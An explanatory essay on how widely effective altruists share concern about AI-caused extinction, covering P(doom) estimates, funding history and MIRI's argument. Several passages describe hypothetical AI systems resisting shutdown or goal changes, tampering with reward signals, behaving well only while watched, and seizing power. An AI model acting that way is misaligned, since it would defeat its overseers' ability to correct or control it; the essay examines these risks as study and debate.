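# How widely effective altruists share the concern that AI could cause human extinction

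## What the question asks, and why concern differs from certainty

Effective altruism is a movement, and a loose set of organisations, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and careers. Concern that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction is widespread in the movement, but near-certainty that it will is not. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can sincerely call AI the most pressing problem in the world, though people easily mistake that claim for a prediction that extinction is likely.

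*Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, describes tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. It lists work on AI as one of five examples of what they do, alongside pandemic prevention, basic medical supplies for poor countries, factory farming and better decision-making in institutions. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the same site, says that people in the movement disagree about which problems to put first, and that it has no central authority or membership. Without a membership, nobody has a list of effective altruists. A survey reaches people who accept the label and read the relevant newsletters, but it misses others who work on the same problems and avoid the name.

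### The organisations involved

The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, but neither contains the other. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, making an AI system's aims match what its developers or humanity intend. Misalignment is a mismatch between the two. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of alignment researchers at only a few thousand.

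The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It holds that extinction is the "default outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI, and it wants development to stop until someone has solved alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), by CHAI's faculty director, gives the group's objective as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

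Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, develops advanced AI while warning of its dangers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the company's seven co-founders, have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband and a philanthropist closely associated with the movement, to help with its safety strategy.

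Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is the largest funder associated with the movement. Coefficient Giving (2025) dated its first AI safety funding to 2015 when it announced the new name. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that many of its staff come from outside effective altruism, though it pays for much of the movement's infrastructure. Coefficient Giving had granted CHAI over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

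Whether concern about AI is "mainstream" in effective altruism depends on whether one counts the people who identify with the movement, the leaders of its organisations, or its spending. These measures can differ. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety at more than $580 million, which is a lot for a small field, but one foundation and its main donors decided to spend it. Spending from a single fortune could make AI a large part of the movement's total even if most effective altruists gave to malaria charities.

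### What a P(doom) refers to

P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability a person assigns to an AI-caused catastrophe. The shorthand doesn't specify what the catastrophe is or when it would happen, so several terms need to be distinguished.

Extinction means no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means humans survive but lose control of their future for good; *Effective altruism in depth* compares their position to that of chimpanzees. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against human wishes, whether or not people die. A dictator seizing power with the help of obedient AI would not count as an AI takeover in this sense, though many in the AI safety community worry about that too. Existential catastrophe is the broadest term, covering extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

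Even these definitions leave room for argument. When organisers surveyed AI safety leaders in February 2026 about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10%, saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. That person's honest answer to the survey would differ from their honest answer to a journalist who asked only about extinction.

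Public statements vary in the same way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes estimates from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team; Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published several estimates of his own in 2023.

| Speaker | Event | Period | Estimate |
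|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Human extinction caused by AI | Unstated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Unstated | 25% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | 22% |
| Christiano | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

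Christiano could answer a question about his P(doom) with 22%, 20% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" means AI takeover, mass death or a ruined future. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those first systems build. The 20% for mass death consists of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war during a period of rapid change. The 46% is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and a further 15% for other ways of ruining the future.

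He also warned that his answer moves from day to day, perhaps 50% on one, 66% on the next and 33% on the one after, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Axios makes a similar point about the AI companies, where a 10% P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Nobody has a run of past superintelligences from which to compute a frequency. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. The lesser milestone of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the work humans do, and each survey defines it in its own way.)

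### From takeover to extinction

The probability of an AI takeover can be very different from the probability of human extinction, as an exchange in the comments on the 2026 leaders' survey shows. A reader asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave his probability of AI takeover in that period, about 35%. He referred the reader to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, with whom he said he mostly agreed, for what would follow a takeover.

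Greenblatt's estimates appear in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts as takeover only a case where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and not by way of deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. Given such a takeover, he guesses that extinction is about 25% likely, and that around half of the people then living die in expectation. Multiplying through:

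- Takeover: 35%
- Extinction by way of takeover: 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%, or about 9%
- Expected share of people killed by way of takeover: 0.35 × 0.50 = 17.5%

The 9% is an illustration, and neither man has offered it as a forecast. It is also not the probability that humans will be extinct within ten years, because Shlegeris was speaking of a takeover within ten years, while Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes in the 300 years after it. Greenblatt has said that he imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years and full extinction perhaps taking much longer.

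Greenblatt agrees that AIs with total power and no motive to spare humans would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boiled the oceans and dismantled the biosphere. But he thinks keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, probably well under a billionth, so a very slight motive might be enough. The AIs might care a little about humans themselves, or other parties might trade with them for human survival. He puts the chance that a small motive exists and is enough at about 70%, then adjusts for the possibility of stronger motives and of AIs that do not want rapid expansion.

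He therefore puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at about 15%. He adds perhaps 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people and 5% for deaths during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which accounts for the other 25 percentage points of his 50% expected death toll.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that AIs would care about humans at least a little. One reader of the notes replied that they could not put more than 10–15% on that. If everyone dies whenever AIs do not care, the chance of extinction given takeover rises to 85% or more, and Shlegeris's 35% estimate for takeover would imply an extinction risk of about 30%. Two people who agree on the chance of takeover can therefore differ threefold on the chance of extinction.

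Greenblatt thinks it should matter little to most people's choices whether extinction after an AI takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humans would lose control of the future either way. This helps explain why so many people in AI safety give a probability of takeover or disempowerment when outsiders ask about extinction. They think most of the loss would already have happened once AI took over.

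### "If we build it" and "it will happen"

A second source of confusion is that a conditional prediction can be mistaken for an overall one. In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Axios included the remark in an article about the odds of extinction, but Christiano did not say in it how likely anyone is to build superintelligence that way.

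A conditional probability says how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. An unconditional one takes in every way the future might go, including those in which the first thing never happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks extinction 95% likely if companies build superintelligence with present methods, and gives a 50% chance that they build it so. Their risk from that route is

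0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, or 47.5%.

The full unconditional figure must also include the other 50% of cases, in which companies use better methods or don't build superintelligence. If the risk in those cases is 4%, they add 0.04 × 0.50 = 2 percentage points, for a total of 49.5%. Suppose a second person shares the 95% estimate but expects governments to intervene, and so thinks there is only a 10% chance that companies will build superintelligence with present methods. For this person, that route contributes only 9.5 percentage points. The two people agree on the technical risk and disagree only about politics, but a reporter who asked each for a P(doom) would probably describe the first as a pessimist and the second as a moderate.

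In 2023, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, assuming realistic efforts to prevent one. With no effort to avoid takeover, he said, the figure would be more like 50%, and perhaps 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. He did not think "no effort" was a fully coherent supposition, since companies want products that work and some of their staff are worried. The same objection applies to many conditional estimates, which depend heavily on a scenario that the speaker has only half described.

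The starkest claims in this debate are also conditional. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine, where he says the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" is that everyone on Earth will die. The condition matters to him. MIRI asks the world to stop developing AI, which would be pointless if its leaders thought the outcome was already fixed. They may still not be hopeful. If someone's conditional estimate is near 100% and they think the condition is very likely to be met, their unconditional estimate is nearly as high.

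### Why a modest probability can be enough

Someone with a fairly low estimate of the risk may still spend a career on the problem. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice based on effective altruist ideas, has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* still carries the highest priority rating. On whether AI could really cause extinction, Zershaaneh Qureshi says in the article's narration, "We're not certain, but we think the risk is worth taking very seriously."

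The reasoning uses expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths. For comparison, *Effective altruism in depth* puts the toll of COVID-19 at over 21 million. *Frequent questions & honest objections* defends such rough calculations for problems where experiments are impossible, such as preventing nuclear war. Berger describes Coefficient Giving's early interest in AI in the same terms: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome, and that justifies this attention."

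Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that at least a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in his lifetime, together with at least a 0.1% chance of a biological one, is enough to support the movement's main practical conclusions. Introductions to effective altruism often begin with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in doing good. In the forum version of the essay, Nanda treats this starting point as an unnecessary distraction. A reader who cares only about the eight billion people already alive has reason enough to accept the movement's conclusions.

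Cause prioritisation, or deciding which problems should get the most money and effort, depends on more than expected deaths. Coefficient Giving also considers how neglected a problem is and whether more money would help. Another invented example shows why the effect of more money matters. Suppose that a billion dollars would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. *Effective altruism in depth* gives about $5,500 as the average cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets, so the AI work would be a much better buy. But if the same billion lowered the risk by only a tenth as much, each life would cost $12,500 and the bednets would be the better buy. No one can measure either reduction, so two effective altruists may agree that the risk is 1% and still donate to different causes.

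The standard objection to expected-value reasoning is that it lets tiny, unreliable probabilities dominate the result. Suppose somebody claims that 10 quadrillion future lives depend on a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of working. The project's expected value is then ten million lives, which beats almost any ordinary charity. Yet no one can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, which would reduce the expected value to ten thousand lives. Anyone can win the argument by claiming a large enough payoff. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks a passer-by out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

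Defenders of AI safety work reply that the probabilities are too high for this to be a case of Pascal's mugging. Nanda's threshold is one in a hundred, and Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is above one in ten. Gregory Lewis, writing for effective altruists, has listed cases in aviation safety and asteroid defence where society takes odds of one in a million seriously. Axios asks readers to imagine an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. Refusing to fly on those planes would be reasonable.

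The reply works if the 1% is sound, and some effective altruists doubt that it is. *The basic argument for AI safety*, another forum essay, holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objected that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in a particular one is very small. That objection seems too quick because it treats every decade alike, when in the past ten years AI systems have learned to write advanced software and solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems. But the essay's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance that it arrives and then kills everyone must be lower. If extinction followed in one case out of ten, the five-year chance of extinction would be 0.1%, which is still far higher than one in a billion and amounts to eight million expected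 deaths.

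## How AI risk spread from MIRI through effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did more than any other funder to spread concern about AI beyond MIRI, the small institute where it began. Yet its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that donors would probably do more good by not giving to MIRI. He later came to think the risk mattered more, but he did not adopt MIRI's view that disaster was the likely result. Many people who took up the concern after him were also less pessimistic than MIRI.

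### MIRI and the first effective altruists

Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first it wanted to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might do enormous harm or even wipe out humanity. It took the name MIRI in 2013.

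A community known as the rationalists formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well, many of which appeared on the blog LessWrong. Its members were discussing AI risk years before the phrase "effective altruism" came into use in 2011. Karnofsky met some of them in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which searches for the charities that do the most good per dollar. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman pointed him to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. They also told him that AI was an especially important part of that work.

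AI risk was therefore one of the movement's concerns from the start, but not the only one. Other people came to effective altruism through GiveWell's recommended charities or the philosopher Peter Singer's writing on poverty, and Karnofsky treats them as a separate group from the people who introduced him to MIRI.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think MIRI was a strong place to give. A year later he put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported MIRI, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour departed from what people expected. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so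 far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

His full critique appeared on LessWrong in 2012. MIRI was then trying to work out a theory of "Friendly" AI, its term at the time for aligned AI, before anyone built AGI. Karnofsky thought the plan was dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if MIRI followed it and built an AGI that it believed to be Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He argued that a small mistake anywhere in the theory could be fatal, and that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

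Karnofsky also thought MIRI had ignored a safer way to build advanced AI, as what he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result without asking. He expected AGI to work as a tool by default because nearly all existing software did, and he thought a tool would have no reason to deceive its user.

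He also thought MIRI's scenario depended on too many specific developments. It assumed a sudden jump to AGI, but ordinary software might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He put the chance at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsense.

Much of the rest of Karnofsky's criticism concerned MIRI's competence. It had few impressive endorsements and few achievements that an outsider could check, and in 2009 a thief had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget. Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if MIRI had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this argument as Pascal's mugging, and noted that MIRI's most prominent people rejected it too. He still called reducing extinction risks a fairly promising area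 for philanthropy, and planned to investigate it further.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's new executive director, thought Karnofsky's complaints were either right, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that MIRI had never clearly explained. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled phoning MIRI's advisers when he took the job. Most told him that nobody from MIRI had asked them for advice before.

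The best reply on tools came from a systems administrator in the same comments. He said that he routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. People turn tools into agents because they get tired of approving the tools' suggestions. AI companies have since done much the same with language models, moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that write and run software. Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would stay a tool now looks like the weakest part of his critique.

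### What changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk first in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. The longer account that Open Philanthropy published alongside it shows that he mainly changed how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012, he had assumed that if the problem were real, some community of computer scientists would know about it. Since almost no computer scientists endorsed MIRI, he inferred that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give.

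Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked in machine learning. He learned that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk, but were uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious. In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how AI might surpass humans and escape their control. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very close to MIRI's, though more carefully put, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

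Instead, the book drew a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher who would later lead CHAI, agreed that there was a problem in giving AI the right values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and had come to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

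Karnofsky found no field of experts that had either refuted or confirmed MIRI's arguments, and he concluded that no one clearly qualified as an expert on the subject. The lack of a refutation is a good reason to stop dismissing the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. Karnofsky also admitted that his growing respect for effective altruists made him more inclined to trust arguments associated with them. A sceptic could fairly object that some of the agreement within the movement came from people trusting one another's judgement.

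### The dispute at EA Global in 2015

Many effective altruists were less persuaded. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who had written sympathetically about the movement, left its 2015 EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area worried, largely because of the attention AI received. People there told him that reducing the risk would be worthwhile however small the chance of success. He called this a Pascal's mugging, since nobody could tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰.

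Defenders replied that MIRI had disowned that argument years earlier, and that Matthews had given no reason to think the chance was anywhere near that small. They argued that uncertainty about whether AI is possible or dangerous should move an estimate towards the middle of the range, not to one in a quadrillion. Rob Wiblin, who spoke at the conference, had compared work on AI risk with volunteering for an American presidential campaign. A volunteer's chance of swinging the result is between one in 100,000 and one in ten million, and hardly anyone calls volunteering irrational for that reason.

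Matthews also suspected that computer scientists had flattered themselves into believing that computer science would save the world. Defenders complained that AI safety people couldn't win, because critics would call them amateurs if they came from any other field. That reply is fair, but it doesn't answer his broader worry that a movement with so little diversity would have blind spots.

His third criticism looks stronger now than it did then. He feared that the obvious way to work on AI safety was to do more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. His critics replied that people could instead do political work, forecasting, or research that would advance safety faster than capability. But Open Philanthropy later gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff describe a continuing dispute among AI safety people over whether the grant sped up the technology they feared. Defenders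 of the grant say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

### Open Philanthropy's decision and its grants

In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He expected its effects to be good on the whole. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident did "not have a high overall likelihood", given that people would try to prevent it.

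He made AI a priority anyway because the stakes were so high and so few people were working on the risks. His biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be more than a century away, but conversations with researchers about open technical problems had changed his view. One such problem was that a system trained to maximise a reward might learn to tamper with its reward signal and then resist anyone who tried to turn it off. At first, the foundation mostly committed senior employees' time. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the foundation's programme officer for AI, said the subject was still taking up a lot of that time.

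By October 2016, the foundation had given about $7.5 million for work on AI risk, including $5.5 million to launch CHAI under Russell, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The list below shows its larger early grants, along with its smaller ones to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

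| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 |
| CHAI | 2016 | $5.5 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2017 | $2.4 million over four years |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2017–2020 | $626,000 in four grants |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2.65 million over two years |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7.7 million |

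(Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), from the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gives the last grant as $6.24 million.)

Open Philanthropy supported MIRI without being convinced by its research. It made the 2016 grant despite "strong reservations", and kept it small partly so that nobody would mistake it for a stronger endorsement. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that the larger grant followed a very positive review of one piece of MIRI's work by an outstanding machine learning researcher, though most of the foundation's technical advisers remained doubtful. The foundation thought MIRI's approach was different enough from everyone else's to have some chance of being extremely valuable.

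The four MIRI grants in the table total about $14.6 million. Campos and Schiff estimate that Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million in the field by 2023, so MIRI received about 4% of the money. CHAI had received more than MIRI by 2022. In 2017, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. If the $3.75 million grant covered that half, MIRI was spending about $2.5 million a year.

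The newer organisations also tended to disagree with MIRI. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 towards effective altruists such as Karnofsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who thought that AI would improve gradually and that researchers had a better chance of making it safe than MIRI believed. MIRI later became more pessimistic, while most of the new money went to people who thought the problem was difficult but solvable.

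### The 2023 statement

In May 2023, the concern reached people with no background in effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of the leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic), hundreds of professors, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

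The statement is strong evidence that serious researchers share the concern, but it gave no probability and proposed no policy, so it reveals almost nothing about how likely they think extinction is. The executives' signatures are harder to interpret because a company may have commercial reasons to describe its product as powerful enough to end the world, though that doesn't explain why academics signed.

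### Where money and careers go now

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, a year of more than 50% growth, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. AI work therefore received at most 35% of the total, excluding any policy grants the foundation counts separately. Biosecurity received another $65 million, which left at least $584 million for everything else, including global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research. The 2026 figure for AI alone would match the foundation's total giving the year before, so AI's share will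 probably rise unless the other programmes grow just as quickly.

Even if MIRI's annual budget had grown tenfold since 2017, to $25 million, it would equal only about 7% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, also directed over $50 million in 2025 to a mixture of AI, nuclear and other work, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2025).

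Global health funding has also kept growing. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI. By the middle of 2026, GiveWell expected to approach or exceed $1 billion for the year, as it announced in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The commitment in the title appears to come from Coefficient Giving. Because Coefficient Giving partly funds GiveWell's recommendations, adding the two organisations' totals would count some money twice.

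One reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), which tracks funding across the movement, calculated that animal welfare funding fell by 23% between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, funding fell by 9% for global health and by 13% for existential risk and the long-term future. The surge in AI funding came after this period.

The boundaries between causes are also becoming less clear. In 2026, Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Such a grant could count as either AI or global health spending, and it has little to do with extinction.

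Careers advice has shifted further toward AI than funding has. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for years while also promoting other problems. In March 2025, it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well, and leave its older material online. That summer it interviewed Karnofsky, who had once declined to recommend MIRI and now worked at Anthropic. According to the summary of *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he believed that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible.

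William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found the movement, argued later in 2025 that effective altruism should make the transition to a world with AGI a central mission. In addition to extinction risk, he included the moral status of AI systems and the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power.

However, the movement's leaders do not want it to become an AI safety movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a 2024 meeting of these leaders, working with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. On average, respondents wanted 26.8% of the movement's resources to go to AI over the next five years, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farm animals. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. Respondents leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective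 altruist ideas, and they strongly agreed that AI safety should recruit many more people from outside the movement.

A sample of 25 people, chosen partly for their work on branding and fundraising, can't represent all the leaders. But the average share they wanted for AI was about the same as in a similar survey in 2019, while the shares for global health and farm animals had gone up. The later rise in Coefficient Giving's AI spending is therefore hard to attribute to a consensus among people like these.

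### Did wealthy funders create the concern?

Some outside critics think money explains why concern about AI risk has spread. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems. They argue that effective altruism and longtermism receive outsized resources because both suit Silicon Valley. They say a company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because its profits are safe if the AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. Meanwhile, they argue, the company avoids questions about its treatment of workers or its data centres' water use.

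They also describe how funders reach politicians. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows access to a senator, but not what Katz advised or whether Heinrich would have acted differently without him.

Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and do not claim that the funders invented them. The dates are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that rich donors manufactured the concern. By 2005, MIRI was already worried about human extinction. It had a wealthy backer, the investor Peter Thiel, but its whole budget in 2009 was $541,080, which is very little money for creating a worldwide fear. Russell had also agreed that there was a problem before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, and his agreement helped persuade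 Karnofsky to spend money on it.

Defenders of AI safety often answer that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of professors share the concern without depending on these funders. This is mostly right, but Bengio is a poor example because Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to the institute he founded six years before he signed the statement (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research*, 2017). Hinton is a better example because he left his job at Google to warn about the technology that had made him famous.

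The funders' influence is easier to see in the size of the field. Open Philanthropy paid for courses, fellowships and research posts, and many people who now work on AI safety would otherwise be doing something else. They may be right about the risk, but their number partly reflects how much money Moskovitz and Tuna chose to give.

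## MIRI and the view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

MIRI has received only a small share of AI safety funding, and its leaders expect a far worse outcome than most people who received the rest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, set out their position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

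### The argument for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but says they could get by with fewer by planning each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe.

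Such a system would also pursue goals, by which MIRI means that it would steer towards an outcome and change its plan when something blocked it. Stockfish, the leading chess program, does this when it tries to win a game, and it needs no desires or feelings to do so. MIRI argues that an AI able to finish long, difficult projects must be just as persistent, or the first few setbacks would defeat it. People who tried to switch it off or change its goal would be obstacles too. MIRI also expects the AI to acquire as much money, computing power and control over events as it can, because these help with almost any goal.

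This would not be dangerous if developers could choose the system's goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that current training methods don't let them. Engineers write a learning algorithm, and the algorithm builds a network that nobody designed. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that people who look inside such a network see only "trillions of fractional numbers". Developers can reward good behaviour, but they can't check whether it comes from the intended goal or from a different goal that good behaviour currently serves.

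The book's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but it didn't make people want as many descendants as possible. It gave them tastes, such as a liking for sugar and fat, that helped them reproduce at the time. People later invented junk food, and then calorie-free sweeteners. The book describes an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose developers train it to keep users engaged. After Mink becomes superintelligent, certain strings of nonsense turn out to trigger its internal measure of engagement more strongly than any human conversation, and it no longer needs humans.

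Mink illustrates a failure of inner alignment, in which developers can't get the goal they chose into the system. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue. MIRI considers both unsolved, but thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, because a badly worded goal could cause a catastrophe only if developers were able to give it to an AI.

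MIRI next claims that almost any goal unrelated to human welfare would leave no room for humans. People depend on land, sunlight and food that a superintelligence could put to other uses, and they might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. Even if the AI didn't see them as a threat, MIRI thinks that heat and waste from self-replicating machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Some optimists reply that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one, a standard result in economics. MIRI answers that this stops being true once the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has, just as humans didn't go on trading with horses after they had cars.

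Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could correct the first serious failure. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it go wrong and fixing it, and AI companies have improved their chatbots in this way. But the way a system behaves when it has no chance of taking over may not show how it would behave when it has one. MIRI compares relying on such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching how they use it in a board game. A clever person who knew they were being watched would play nicely whatever they intended. Developers could only find out how a superintelligence behaves with a real chance of taking over by giving it one, and if they had predicted wrongly, everyone would die before they could correct the mistake.

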